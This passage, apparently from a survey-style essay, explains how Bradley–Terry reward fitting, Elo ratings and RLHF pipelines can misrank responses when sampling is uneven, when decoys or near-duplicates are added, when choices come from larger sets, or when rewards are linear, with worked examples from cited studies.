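The weighted Borda rule applies only if all items face the same pool of opponents. With four or more items, many designs don't meet this condition. For example, if each comparison pits a response from a new model against one from an old model, responses typical of the new model mostly face responses typical of the old one, and vice versa. Combining comparisons from several versions of a model causes a similar problem. Even if all items share one pool of opponents within each version's comparisons, they generally don't in the combined data.

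The fitted order can then contradict every possible weighted Borda score. A five-player example from Tang and colleagues shows this, and it still works after dropping the strongest player, which leaves four items:

| Comparison | Share choosing the first item | Do people compare this pair? |
|---|---|---|
| W over X | 60% | No |
| W over Y | 70% | Yes |
| W over Z | 99% | No |
| X over Y | 60% | No |
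| X over Z | 99% | Yes |
| Y over Z | 51% | Yes |

W does at least as well as X against every opponent, so W has the higher weighted Borda score for any μ. Yet the limiting scores are 4.60 for X, 0.89 for W, 0.04 for Y and 0 for Z. The fit predicts that X beats W 98% of the time, but W wins 60% of the time. X scores high because it beats Z 99% of the time. Y and Z are almost even in direct comparisons, so the fit gives them nearly equal scores, although Z does far worse than Y against both W and X. A few comparisons of the missing pairs would not correct the order, because the limiting scores change gradually with the weights.

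Confidence intervals do not show this. Tang and colleagues simulated 10,000 games from the five-player version and resampled them 100 times. The 90% intervals were 4.18 to 4.68 for the player in X's position and 0.72 to 1.17 for the player in W's.

### Matching opponents by current rating

Chess federations and gaming sites usually update ratings after every game instead of refitting them all. The Elo system predicts a result from the difference in ratings, then moves each player's rating in proportion to the gap between the actual result and the prediction. Many sites also use the ratings to find opponents of similar strength, so the ratings help determine how often each pair plays.

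In the three-item example, this feedback would help A. C is rated well below the other two, so a system that pairs items with similar ratings would compare A with B more often than it compares either with C. Once the A–B pair is compared more than 1.4 times as often as each of the other pairs, A leads, in agreement with the majority.

Matching by rating can also stretch the scale. In the earlier example where half of the raters toss a coin, people choose X over Y 73% of the time, Y over Z 73%, and X over Z 75%. When all pairs have equal weight, the gap between the scores of X and Z is 1.42. If raters compare only neighbours, the gap grows to 1.95, and the fit predicts that X beats Z 88% of the time. The order is the same, but a policy trained on these scores would favour X more strongly.

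Tang and colleagues studied how Elo performs when its assumptions fail. They collected eight datasets, seven from games and sports and one of about 1.5 million Chatbot Arena votes. To test the Bradley–Terry model, they split each dataset in half, used one half to build two extra predictors, and checked whether these improved predictions in the other half. If fixed Bradley–Terry scores had generated the results, the extra predictors should not have improved the predictions. The test rejected the model in all eight datasets, with p-values from 0.001 for Chatbot Arena to below 10⁻¹⁰ for five of the games.

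The test assumes that players' strengths are constant, so a rejection can mean that they changed over time. For Chatbot Arena and the card game Hearthstone, the test did not reject the model with the first pair of predictors, but did with another pair that Tang and colleagues designed afterward. The evidence against the model in these two datasets is therefore somewhat weaker than the p-values suggest. Another test, which allows for opponents chosen based on earlier results, rejected the model in all eight datasets at one of its two settings and in six at the other.

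They then compared Elo's predictions with those of Elo2k, a more flexible system that gives each player a list of numbers and can represent cycles. The loss is the average negative log-likelihood of the next result, so lower is better. Guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 0.693.

| Dataset | Games per player | Correlation between opponents' ratings | Elo loss | Elo2k loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
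| Renju | 50 | 0.36 | 0.604 | 0.611 |
| Chess | 125 | 0.40 | 0.639 | 0.639 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.19 | 0.624 | 0.637 |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.57 | 0.673 | 0.679 |
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.46 | 0.571 | 0.583 |
| Go | 60 | 0.29 | 0.644 | 0.637 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.37 | 0.661 | 0.661 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | −0.07 | 0.690 | 0.685 |

Elo predicted better on five datasets, though only marginally on Chatbot Arena. Elo2k predicted better on Go and Hearthstone, and very slightly better on chess. But TrueSkill, which like Elo ranks players by a single number, beat Elo2k on both chess and Go.

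Tang and colleagues attribute Elo's success mainly to sparse data. A more flexible system can fit the true probabilities more closely, but it needs many more games to learn its extra parameters. In simulations with 1,000 players, Elo still predicted reasonably well when players' strengths drifted and they met only opponents of similar rank, while Elo2k became much worse. Elo2k had almost no advantage on Chatbot Arena, which has plenty of data, even when Tang and colleagues chose its parameters with hindsight. This fits Xing's finding that the votes depart only slightly from the Bradley–Terry model.

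Good predictions do not guarantee a good ranking, however. Elo's updates are steps of gradient descent on the Bradley–Terry loss, so with a suitable step size its average loss approaches that of the best fixed scores. The excess shrinks in proportion to the square root of the ratio of players to games. This guarantee covers only the games that are played. If W and X never meet, Elo can rank them in the wrong order and still predict every scheduled game as well as possible.

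### Uneven sampling on Chatbot Arena

The same difficulty arises on leaderboards because models join at different times and meet different opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains why Chatbot Arena uses Bradley–Terry scores instead of average win rates, which count a win over a weak model the same as a win over a strong one. The fit adjusts for the strength of opponents, but this adjustment is only as reliable as the Bradley–Terry model's predictions for matches that did not take place.

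The weights on Chatbot Arena are far from equal. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) quotes findings by Singh and colleagues that the site samples proprietary models more often than open ones and removes fewer of them. Singh and colleagues were mainly concerned that this gives some companies more training data. When the Bradley–Terry model is false, uneven sampling and removals can also shift the scores directly, by changing how much each opponent counts.

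How far the scores shift depends on the size of the violations. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between related models are more one-sided than their scores predict. With ties excluded, the log odds were 1.37 times as large as the score gap predicts for versions of the same model, 1.26 times for different sizes of one generation, and 1.12 times for other models from the same company.

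Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, while their results against shared opponents implied a win rate of 60.3%. These percentages correspond to score gaps of 0.61 and 0.42, or 105 and 73 points on the usual Elo scale. The fitted gap would be close to 0.61 if the two models mostly met each other and close to 0.42 if they mostly met other models.

Sampling around a model's launch does not seem to explain the pattern. When Bakshi and colleagues removed each model's first four weeks, the multiplier for versions of the same model rose to 1.64, and the other two became 1.23. Their correction for related models hardly changed the leaderboard's order, so this violation is probably too small for uneven sampling to change many models' ranks. The violation matters more to a company that wants to know by how much a new version beats the old one.

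### When each round of training changes the next comparisons

Developers often collect comparisons of the current model's responses, train on them, and then repeat the process with the new model's responses. Each round changes μ. If a Bradley–Terry model is true and every round starts training from the same original model, the fit returns the same scores and training produces the same policy. If no Bradley–Terry model is true, a new round can change the order of the scores even though nobody's preferences have changed.

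In the three-item example, suppose the original model generates A, B and C equally often, and β = 1. The first fit puts B ahead, and the tuned policy generates A 40% of the time, B 45% and C 15%. Because C's share is now below 26.3%, a second fit, using comparisons sampled from this policy, puts A ahead by 0.18. Tuning the original model with the new scores gives 47% A, 39% B and 14% C. Here the second round corrects the first because C, the bad response that had inflated B's score, has become rarer.

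When majorities form a cycle, there may be no stable result. Suppose paper beats rock, scissors beats paper and rock beats scissors, each 60% of the time. With equal sampling, all three have the same score. If a policy generates rock half the time and the others a quarter each, the weighted Borda scores are 0.525 for paper, 0.500 for rock and 0.475 for scissors. The next policy shifts towards paper, which raises the score of scissors, and the scores keep shifting.

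Chen and colleagues work out when this motion dies away for IPO. Their model has three settings. The first, λ, is the share of responses sampled from the current policy instead of a fixed source. The second, α, measures how far the starting model for each round follows the current policy, from 0 for a fixed starting model to 1 for complete replacement. The third, b, is the strength of the update, equal to 1/β in the notation used here. If each majority in a cycle of three is 50% plus m, and both the original model and the fixed source are uniform, the policies oscillate without settling when

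α² + m²b²λ²/3 > 1.

With 60% majorities, a fixed starting model and all responses sampled from the current policy, this requires b above 17. With α = 0.9, it requires b above 7.6. Sampling more responses from a fixed source, making smaller updates and keeping the starting model closer to the original each help prevent oscillation.

When preferences are consistent, the risk is instead that the policy concentrates too heavily on one response. This can happen when each round starts from the policy that the last one produced, because the rewards accumulate. With a true Bradley–Terry model, strengths of 4, 2 and 1, β = 1 and a uniform original model, the best response has a 57% share after one round and 88% after three, even though the scores are the same every round. For IPO, Chen and colleagues prove that, under a slightly stricter form of strong stochastic transitivity, the best response's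 share approaches 100% when α = 1. A smaller α prevents complete collapse, but the policy can still become very concentrated if updates are strong and most samples come from the current policy.

They tested these predictions on sets of four responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses on several attributes. For each pair of responses, they picked an attribute at random and converted the difference in ratings into a comparison probability. This produced 118 sets with cycles and 4,924 that satisfied strong stochastic transitivity. Over 3,000 simulated rounds, stronger feedback made the oscillations larger on average in the sets with cycles and the policies more concentrated in the transitive sets. The simulations support the theory for probabilities built from human ratings, but switching attributes from pair to pair can itself create cycles, so the number of sets with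 cycles doesn't show how often cycles occur in real comparisons.

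## What happens when alternatives are added, duplicated or shown in larger sets

Adding a new item to the pool can reverse the order of two existing items, as can changing how often people compare each pair. If the Bradley–Terry model is true of the enlarged pool, the gaps between the existing items' limiting scores stay the same. Otherwise, the gaps can change or reverse, even when the new item is a poor response or a near-copy of an old one. When people choose from more than two items at once, the usual fit can also rank a minority's favourite first, even though it would order the same items correctly using pairs.

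### A decoy that changes the scores but not the choices

Suppose people first compare only A and B from the three-item example. They choose A 60% of the time, so the fit scores A higher by 0.405. The developer then adds C, a worse version of B, and collects equal numbers of comparisons for all three pairs. People still choose A over B 60% of the time, but the fit now scores B higher by 0.116. The fitted probability that people choose B over A rises from 40% to 53%.

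This resembles the attraction effect, but in the experiments by Huber and colleagues, the decoy changed what people chose. Here, the fit alone makes B's score jump when C is added, so the jump is not evidence that C influenced any annotator.

A leads B by 20 points in their direct comparisons, but adding C more than cancels this lead, because B's win rate against C is 28 points higher than A's. Adding a worse version of A could reverse the order again. If people chose A over this new item 88% of the time and B over it 40% of the time, A would gain 48 points on B and move back in front. The order of A and B can therefore depend on which of them has more worse versions of itself in the pool.

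Arrow's IIA applies to a fixed set of alternatives, so adding C does not strictly violate it. But the fit does violate IIA when C is present throughout. In the strategic voting example, a fall in B's share against C from 88% to 79% put A first.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, demonstrated the reversal with a trained language model. They simulated a population in which three out of five people rank the colours blue, red, green, and the other two rank them red, green, blue. As in the three-item example, blue beats each of the other colours 60% of the time, but red beats green 100% of the time instead of 88%. Red has the highest average win rate, at 70%, followed by blue at 60% and green at 20%.

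They sampled 2,048 comparisons from this population, trained a reward model on them, and tuned a policy to maximise the reward. Both models started from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The tuned policy named red as its favourite colour almost every time. When they repeated the process with only red and blue, the new policy named blue almost every time. Another policy, trained to approximate a voting rule called maximal lotteries, named blue in both cases.

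Sampling noise is unlikely to explain red's lead in average win rate, which is nearly five standard errors with about 680 comparisons per pair. But the tuned policy names red almost every time partly because Maura-Rivero and colleagues did not penalise departures from the starting model, so even a small difference in reward could decide the outcome. The limiting scores of red and blue differ by 0.31, so with a penalty weight of β = 1 and a starting model that named both equally often, the policy would name red only about 1.4 times as often as blue.

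The prompt also differed between the two runs (the two-colour version omitted green), so the experiment did not isolate the effect of the training data. However, the Borda theorem predicts the same reversal with an unchanged prompt.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues say that RLHF violates IIA, and Xu and colleagues object that it assumes IIA. Both claims are correct, because the scores obey Luce's IIA but the procedure that produces them violates Arrow's IIA.

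### Duplicates in the pool

A clone is an item so similar to another that people treat the two as interchangeable. In 1987, Nicolaus Tideman proposed that voting rules should be independent of clones. Under this criterion, adding a clone of one candidate should not affect whether any unrelated candidate wins, though the clone may win in place of the original. Borda's rule and the Bradley–Terry fit both fail this test.

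The three-item example shows how. Suppose a developer adds an exact duplicate of one item, people split evenly between it and the original, and every pair gets the same number of comparisons:

| Pool | A's score minus B's |
|---|---|
| A, B | 0.41 |
| A, B, C | −0.12 |
| A, B, C, duplicate of C | −0.41 |
| A, B, duplicate of B, C | 0.02 |

Duplicating C more than triples B's lead, because B now has two opponents that it beats 88% of the time. Duplicating B puts A ahead, because A beats the duplicate 60% of the time, while B only ties with it.

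Near-duplicates are common among generated responses. Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model's answers to a prompt tend to cluster around a few kinds of content and style, so the same answer appears in many paraphrases, orders and lengths. The number of variants may therefore reflect how a developer sampled and filtered responses more than what people prefer. A developer can merge exact duplicates before training, but near-duplicates are harder to handle.

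Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, give a definition that covers near-copies. Each response is a point in some space, and the distance between two points measures how different the responses are. A fitting method is robust to approximate clones if, for every pool and every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding a response within ε of an existing one has two results:

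- the new response and the one it resembles get scores within δ of each other;
- no existing response's score changes by more than δ.

The definition assumes that observed choice shares equal the true comparison probabilities. With little data, even an exact clone can be informative, because comparisons with the clone provide more information about the original. The definition also depends on the scores themselves and not just the gaps between them, so Procaccia and colleagues study fits with a penalty on squared scores, which fixes the constant that could otherwise be added to every score.

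They prove that the standard penalised fit is not robust, using a population of three types, each of which follows its own Bradley–Terry model. The first type makes up 40% of the population and gives X, Y and Z strengths of 100, 10 and 1. The other two types make up 30% each, with strengths of 10, 1 and 100 and of 1, 100 and 10. Combining their choices gives:

| Item | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Average win rate | Average win rate after duplicating Z |
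|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 64% | 45% | 0.545 | 0.514 |
| Y | 36% | – | 64% | 0.500 | 0.546 |
| Z | 55% | 36% | – | 0.455 | 0.470 |

X ranks first in the original pool, but Y ranks first once the pool contains two copies of Z. The copies are at distance zero, so requiring closer clones would not prevent this change. The majorities here form a cycle, but the three-item example shows that duplicates can change the winner even without a cycle.

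### Giving near-duplicates less weight

Procaccia and colleagues propose a weighted fit in which near-duplicates share the influence that one response would have had. The weight ω(a) of a response is the fraction of the whole space of possible responses that lies closer to a than to any other response in the pool. The weights add up to 1. The fit then maximises

Σ ω(a) ω(b) × { p(a,b) ln q(a,b) + p(b,a) ln q(b,a) } − (λ/2) × Σ ω(a) r(a)²,

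where the first sum runs over pairs, the second runs over items, and λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty.

Their illustration uses a square with sides of length 1 and responses at three of its corners, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1). The corresponding weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-clone of the third response at (0.9,1) changes them as follows:

| Response | Weight before | Weight after |
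|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1,0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1,1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9,1) | – | 0.395 |

The third response and its near-clone have a combined weight of 0.42, close to the 0.375 that the third response had alone. Most of the combined weight is on the near-clone because the original is in a corner, where little of the space is closer to the original than to the clone. This uneven split has little effect on the other responses, which do about equally well against either one.

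By the theorem, the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones if, for some constant K, every annotator's rewards for any two responses differ by at most K times the distance between them. The proof bounds the change to the objective in three steps. Adding a clone at distance ε changes each region's total weight by an amount of order ε. Dividing a region's weight between two responses with identical win rates doesn't change the scores. Replacing those identical win rates with the clone's actual ones changes the objective by another amount of order ε. Because the penalty makes the objective curve away from its maximum, the scores change by at most a constant times √ε. The bound is looser when the penalty is weaker.

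The weighted fit ranks responses by their average win rate, with each opponent b counted in proportion to ω(b), so it gives the same order as a standard fit to responses drawn with those probabilities. Procaccia and colleagues also interpret it as an approximation to a standard fit on the entire space, with each missing response replaced by the nearest one in the pool. When all the responses have equal weights, the weighted and standard fits agree, apart from a rescaling of the penalty. The weighted fit, like the standard fit, can therefore rank one response above another that a majority prefers.

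They tested the method on the request "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, wrote descriptions that focused on romance, art or food. It also simulated three types of annotators, in shares of 40%, 30% and 30%, whose interests followed the pattern of the X, Y and Z example. There were two datasets of 1,000 comparisons each. One covered only these three topics, and the other added "restaurants" as a near-clone of food.

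The standard reward model gave romance the highest average score with the first dataset and art the highest with the second, as the theory predicts. The weighted reward model gave each topic roughly the same average score with both datasets. This shows that the problem and the remedy can carry over to neural networks and real text. But the experiment used one prompt and a population designed to produce the reversal, so it can't show how often clones affect real reward models. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge this and add that ordinary answers to the prompt might not divide so clearly by topic.

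### What a similarity measure has to supply

The weighted fit requires a way to represent responses as points, a measure of distance between them, and a definition of the whole space. The experiment used embeddings (numerical representations of text) from another OpenAI model and defined the space as a high-dimensional cube. Most points in such a cube don't correspond to any text, so the weights depend partly on the volume of empty regions. Procaccia and colleagues report similar results with other choices of space.

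Items with similar wording can differ in value. Suppose again that, in the three-item example, C is B's explanation with a mistake in it. An embedding could place B and C close together and far from A, which might give A a weight of 0.5 and the other two 0.25 each. If an item's comparison with itself counts as half a win, the weighted win rates would then be 0.550 for A and 0.545 for B, so A would rank first. With the same annotator choices, a measure that reflected correctness might separate all three equally, and B would rank first.

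The theorem allows similar texts to differ greatly in value if K is large, but it then guarantees a small change in the scores only when a new response is extremely close to an old one. An embedding that puts the correct explanation farther from the flawed one would allow a smaller K.

Weighting by volume also gives unusual responses a lot of influence. A meaningless string of characters could be far from every other response and so receive a large weight. The order of the sensible responses would then depend heavily on how often each beats that string. Procaccia and colleagues note that other weighting schemes could also work and leave the comparison to future research.

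Halpern and colleagues write that the method shifts the burden from detecting duplicates to "specifying when responses count as close". Replacing the Bradley–Terry fit with maximal lotteries doesn't entirely remove this difficulty. Exact duplicates don't affect maximal lotteries, but they point out that approximate clones can change the result, however close the clones are to exact.

### Choosing one response from several

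Luce's formula sets P(a | S), the probability of choosing a from a set S, equal to a's strength divided by the total strength of the items in S. A developer can use it to fit scores to choices from larger sets by maximum likelihood, just as with pairs. Xu and colleagues mention one source of such data, a tool that suggests several replies to a human customer service agent. The agent's selection provides feedback for training.

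In the pet example, people are evenly divided between dogs and cats, and a fit to pairwise choices gives "dog", "cat" and "feline" equal scores. When people choose from all three words, however, half choose "dog" and a quarter choose each of the others, so a fit to those choices scores "dog" above "cat" by ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

With a less even population, the order can be wrong too. Suppose 60% of people like two equivalent messages, y₁ and y₂, and 40% like only y₃. Offered all three, people choose y₁ 30% of the time, y₂ 30% and y₃ 40%. The fit matches these shares exactly, which makes the score of y₃ higher than each of the others by

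ln(0.4/0.3) = ln(4/3) = 0.29.

In pairs, people choose y₁ over y₃ 60% of the time, y₂ over y₃ 60%, and y₁ over y₂ 50%. The cycle sum is zero, so Bradley–Terry scores fit these data perfectly even though y₁ and y₂ are clones, and they put both above y₃ by ln(3/2) = 0.41. When all three are shown together, y₁ and y₂ split their supporters, so each gets a smaller share of the choices and Luce's formula underestimates its value.

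Xu and colleagues prove a more general result. Each query contains k messages that the starting model generates independently. Each person likes one of two kinds of message, is indifferent between messages of the same kind, and chooses a message of the preferred kind whenever one is available. The fit gives each kind a single score. If ζ is the probability that the starting model generates the majority's preferred kind, the minority's kind gets the higher score with enough data when the majority's share of the population is below

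F(ζ) = (ζ − ζ^k) / [1 − ζ^k − (1 − ζ)^k].

F(ζ) is the average share of messages of the majority's kind in queries that contain both kinds. For pairs, this share is always 50%, so the majority's kind always scores higher. With ζ = 0.8, F(ζ) rises to 60% for three messages and 66% for four. A 60% majority is therefore at the threshold F(ζ) with three messages and below it with four.

The failure gets more likely as the starting model gets better at producing what most people want, because the same supporters are then split among more messages of the majority's kind. If the starting model generated both kinds equally often, F would be 50% for every k and the majority's kind would always score higher.

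Xu and colleagues also demonstrated the failure with a neural reward model in 2023. They collected answers to the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which tended to be concise, and GPT-4, which tended to give more detail. They also had GPT-4 simulate the annotators, instructing it to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. The simulated annotators chose an answer from GPT-4 about 70% of the time, whatever the number of options.

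The reward model was a small version of Google's PaLM 2, and each training set contained 800 queries. When each query had one answer from each model, the reward model predicted about 70% of the choices in test pairs. When each query had one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, its accuracy on the same kind of test pairs fell below 50%, and it tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher. Luce's formula predicts this reversal, because GPT-3.5's single answer gets 30% of the choices while each of GPT-4's three answers gets about 23%. Xu and colleagues say other prompts gave similar results but report only this one, and they did not test human annotators.

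Duplicates can distort the results of some training methods even when people compare responses in pairs. Inclusive learning, another method that Xu and colleagues examine, scores a response by the logarithm of the policy's probability for it. Unlike DPO, it does not first divide that probability by the starting model's. Suppose 60% of people like an idea with 10 possible phrasings and 40% like another with 100. If we ignore the penalty for departing from the starting model, the fit to pairs makes each phrasing of the first idea 1.5 times as probable as each phrasing of the second. The ideas' total probabilities are then in the ratio 15 to 100, so the policy expresses the more popular idea only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues infer that this method would favour longer messages, because a long message usually has more possible phrasings.

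### Recording one winner or a whole ranking

Xu and colleagues suggest that converting a choice from a larger set into several pairwise choices might give more robust results, but they did not test this. Whether it helps depends on what the annotators report. If they report only the winner, the developer can record that it beat each of the other responses, but learns nothing about how the losers compare. Among the recorded comparisons of a and b, the share won by a is then

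P(a | S) / [P(a | S) + P(b | S)].

The log odds are ln P(a | S) − ln P(b | S), which equals the score difference in Luce's formula. So when everyone chooses from the same set, this conversion leaves the scores unchanged.

A full ranking also shows how the losers compare. Suppose a query has one concise answer and three detailed ones, 70% of annotators prefer detail, and annotators have no preference between answers of the same kind. The results are:

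| Data | Share of recorded comparisons between the two kinds won by detailed answers | Score of a detailed answer minus the concise one |
|---|---|---|
| One answer of each kind | 70% | 0.85 |
| Best of four, fitted with Luce's formula | – | −0.25 |
| Best of four, recorded as three pairs | 44% | −0.25 |
| Ranking of four, recorded as six pairs | 70% | 0.85 |

When annotators pick only a winner, a choice by someone who prefers detail records one win for a detailed answer over the concise one, while a choice by someone who prefers brevity records three wins for the concise answer over detailed ones. A full ranking records three comparisons between the concise answer and detailed ones in either case, so the imbalance disappears.

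Developers can also fit a ranking without splitting it into pairs. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, first of the best item, then of the best of those left, and so on, and applies Luce's formula to each one. In the example with y₁, y₂ and y₃, it correctly puts the majority's messages above y₃, but by ln 2 = 0.69, a larger gap than the 0.41 from pairs.

Collecting full rankings does not solve the decoy problem. If people rank A, B and C and the developer splits the rankings into pairs, the fit still puts B first whenever the pairwise shares match those in the three-item example. Context effects may also change the rankings, because annotators see all the items together.

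In their 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues describe pairwise choices as the typical form of feedback and say that developers often convert rankings into pairs. OpenAI's published ranking procedure is one example. If so, standard pipelines mostly avoid the failure that comes from fitting Luce's formula to single choices from larger sets. But companies don't have to publish how they collect data, so the survey may not describe their latest methods.

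Larger sets can also provide information that pairs lack. In the pet example, choices among all three words can show that "cat" and "feline" have the same supporters. Halpern and colleagues cite work by Cherapanamjeri and others showing that, under suitable assumptions about people's utilities, best-of-three choices identify the underlying preferences almost completely. Luce's formula does not allow similar items to draw on the same supporters, so a developer needs a model that does in order to use this information.

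## What changes when a parametric model supplies the scores

The Borda theorem assumes that every item has its own free score, but reward-modelling data are too sparse for that. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, another use of the Bradley–Terry model, where 130 language models shared more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each. In reward modelling, the items are prompt–response pairs, and each typically appears in one comparison, so there are only N/2 comparisons for N items. Estimating N separate scores requires at least on the order of N log N random comparisons.

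If each response had its own free score, fitting the scores to such data would make the gap between winner and loser infinite in every comparison. No two comparisons share a response, so the fit could not place either response relative to the others. It would also provide no score for a new response. Developers therefore compute every score with one function, whose parameters are the same for all prompts and responses.

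### Matching feature totals

The simplest such function is linear. Let φ(x) be a list of d numbers that describe a prompt and response x, such as an embedding, and let

r(x) = θ·φ(x),

where θ is a list of d weights. Fitting θ by maximum likelihood is a logistic regression on the difference between two items' features. At the best weights, the slope of the log-likelihood is zero, so

Σ w(a,b) [p(a,b) − q(a,b)] [φ(a) − φ(b)] = 0, summed over pairs.

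Grouping the terms by item gives

Σ W(a) φ(a) = Σ Ŵ(a) φ(a), summed over items,

where W(a) is a's actual share of the wins and Ŵ(a) is the share that the fit predicts. If one of the features is length, for example, the total length of the chosen responses must equal the total that the fit predicts. The fit can get each item's wins wrong as long as the errors cancel in every feature. The free-score condition is the special case in which each item has a feature of its own, equal to 1 for that item and 0 for the others.

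In the three-item example, suppose the only feature equals 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. With 100 comparisons of each pair, the best weight is 0.48:

| Item | Feature | Actual wins | Predicted wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 120 | 134 |
| B | 1 | 128 | 100 |
| C | 0 | 52 | 66 |

Both columns of wins give a feature total of 368. B has the most wins, but A now has the highest score. No weight could put B first, because B's feature value lies between the other two. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) point out in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that a linear reward can produce only two of the six possible rankings of three points on a line.

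The same condition holds for a neural network wherever training has converged, except that the gradient of a's score with respect to the parameters replaces φ(a). This gradient depends on the parameters, so the network in effect learns its own features.

The features also determine which votes the fit combines, because a linear reward predicts the same probability for any two comparisons with the same feature difference, even if their prompts differ. Suppose the only feature records whether a response contains a bulleted list, and responses with lists win 55% of their comparisons against responses without them. The fit then adds ln(55/45) = 0.20 to the score of every response with a list, even on prompts where nearly everyone prefers prose.

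### Overruling a unanimous preference

With free scores and equal sampling, if every annotator has a consistent ranking, the fit ranks one response above another whenever all annotators do (Pareto optimality). In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove that this guarantee can fail when rewards are linear, even if the data contain every annotator's complete ranking. They assume that each annotator's ranking comes from some linear reward, so the failure can occur even when the features omit nothing that annotators care about.

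Their construction has six items, each described by two features. In one case, three-quarters of annotators rank the items X, X′, Y, Y′, Z′, Z, the order given by weights of (1, 4). The rest rank them Z′, Z, Y′, Y, X′, X, the order given by weights of (−1, 0). Both groups prefer Z′ to Z but disagree about every other pair.

| Item | Features | Average win rate | Fitted linear reward |
|---|---|---|---|
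| X | (2, 1) | 0.75 | 1.51 |
| X′ | (1.9, 1) | 0.65 | 1.44 |
| Y | (1, 1) | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Y′ | (0.9, 1) | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Z′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.40 | −0.07 |
| Z | (0, 0) | 0.20 | 0 |

The linear fit ranks Z above Z′ and predicts that people choose Z′ over Z 48% of the time, although everyone chooses Z′. A fit with a separate score for each item would rank the items by average win rate, which puts Z′ well ahead of Z.

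The proof builds this reversal in stages:

1. Start with only X, Y and Z. Two weights can produce any gaps between three items that don't lie on a line, so the linear fit is as flexible as free scores. The best scores are evenly spaced, 0.76 apart, which corresponds to weights of (0.76, 0). The second feature has no effect.
2. Add a copy of each item with exactly the same features. Every comparison between different originals now appears four times. A linear reward always predicts 50% for an item against its own copy, so those comparisons add only a constant, and the best weights stay the same.
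3. Move each copy slightly. Z′ goes down by 0.1 on the first feature and up by 0.05 on the second. With weights of (0.76, 0), this lowers its reward. Both groups nevertheless prefer Z′, one because it values the second feature highly and the other because it dislikes the first.
4. Refit. Small changes in the features move the best weights only slightly, here to (0.71, 0.08), so Z′ still has a lower reward than Z.

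Nasipuri and colleagues note that the original proof gives incorrect weights for the larger group, but the mistake can be fixed, and the weights of (1, 4) above avoid it.

The theorem covers any strictly convex loss function, and any convex one that never decreases as the reward gap grows in the wrong direction. In both cases, the loss must be lower at some gap than at a gap of zero. Bradley–Terry, exponential and hinge losses all qualify. The fit also violates pairwise majority consistency, because a linear reward could produce the larger group's ranking, which agrees with the majority on every pair.

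The fit doesn't produce that ranking because putting Z′ and Z in the right order would improve one prediction and make many others worse. Weights proportional to (1, 4) make the gap between Y and Z five times the gap between X and Y, but annotators split 75 to 25 on both pairs, so similar, moderate gaps have a higher likelihood.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, describe this as a limited budget. When annotators disagree, large weights make confident predictions that are often wrong, so minimizing the loss keeps the weights small. Common comparisons, and those between items with very different features, then have the most influence on how the fit uses those weights. If the total size of the weights is capped, the same reversal can occur with a single, perfectly consistent annotator.

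The result therefore depends more on the assumption that many items share few parameters than on the convexity of the loss. Ge and colleagues show that a linear version of the Kemeny voting rule, which chooses the linear reward with the fewest pairwise disagreements, can also violate unanimity, although its loss is not convex.

The theorem shows that reversals are possible, but not how common they are. Halpern and colleagues consider perfect unanimity unlikely in practice and note that developers often train the embedding along with the final layer instead of holding it fixed. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that unanimity matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A response could then be worse than another on all three and still get a higher reward. The construction suggests looking for reversals among responses with similar embeddings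 but different quality.

### Richer rewards and more even data

A more flexible reward function can have the same problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that polynomial rewards of any fixed degree can violate both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency, even with two features and three annotators. Their construction for degree k uses k(k + 1) + 2 items, so 4 items are enough for a linear reward and 8 for a quadratic. The annotators agree on only one pair. The other items force the best polynomial to stay close to a linear function that ranks that pair in the wrong order.

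They prove a similar result for unanimity in neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, as long as the parameters have a suitable upper limit. In both results, the dataset grows with the model. For any given dataset, a sufficiently large model can score each response independently and recover the free-score guarantees. But those guarantees don't cover responses outside the dataset, whose scores depend on how the model generalizes.

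Hollender and Kraiczy also show that a linear reward can respect unanimity if the developer chooses comparisons whose feature differences all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. For a Bradley–Terry fit, the feature-matching condition explains why. An annotator with weights v always chooses the response that scores higher under v, so the average feature difference between chosen and rejected responses points along v. The average that the fit predicts points along θ. Matching the two makes θ point along the average of the annotators' directions, with each annotator counted equally. If all the annotators prefer one response to another, the fitted reward therefore ranks it higher too, even if nobody has compared the two.

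The fitted model can still give a lower reward to the response that most annotators prefer. Suppose 60% of annotators care only about the first feature and 40% only about the second. The fitted weights are then proportional to (3, 2). A response that is 1 unit better than another on the first feature and 2 units worse on the second gets a lower reward, although 60% of annotators prefer it.

Hollender and Kraiczy call this setting idealised, and real data are unlikely to match it. A developer can choose which texts to compare but can't easily produce texts whose embeddings differ in every direction equally often. The result is mainly useful as a reason to study whether reweighting the data reduces violations.

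### Imposing the conditions directly

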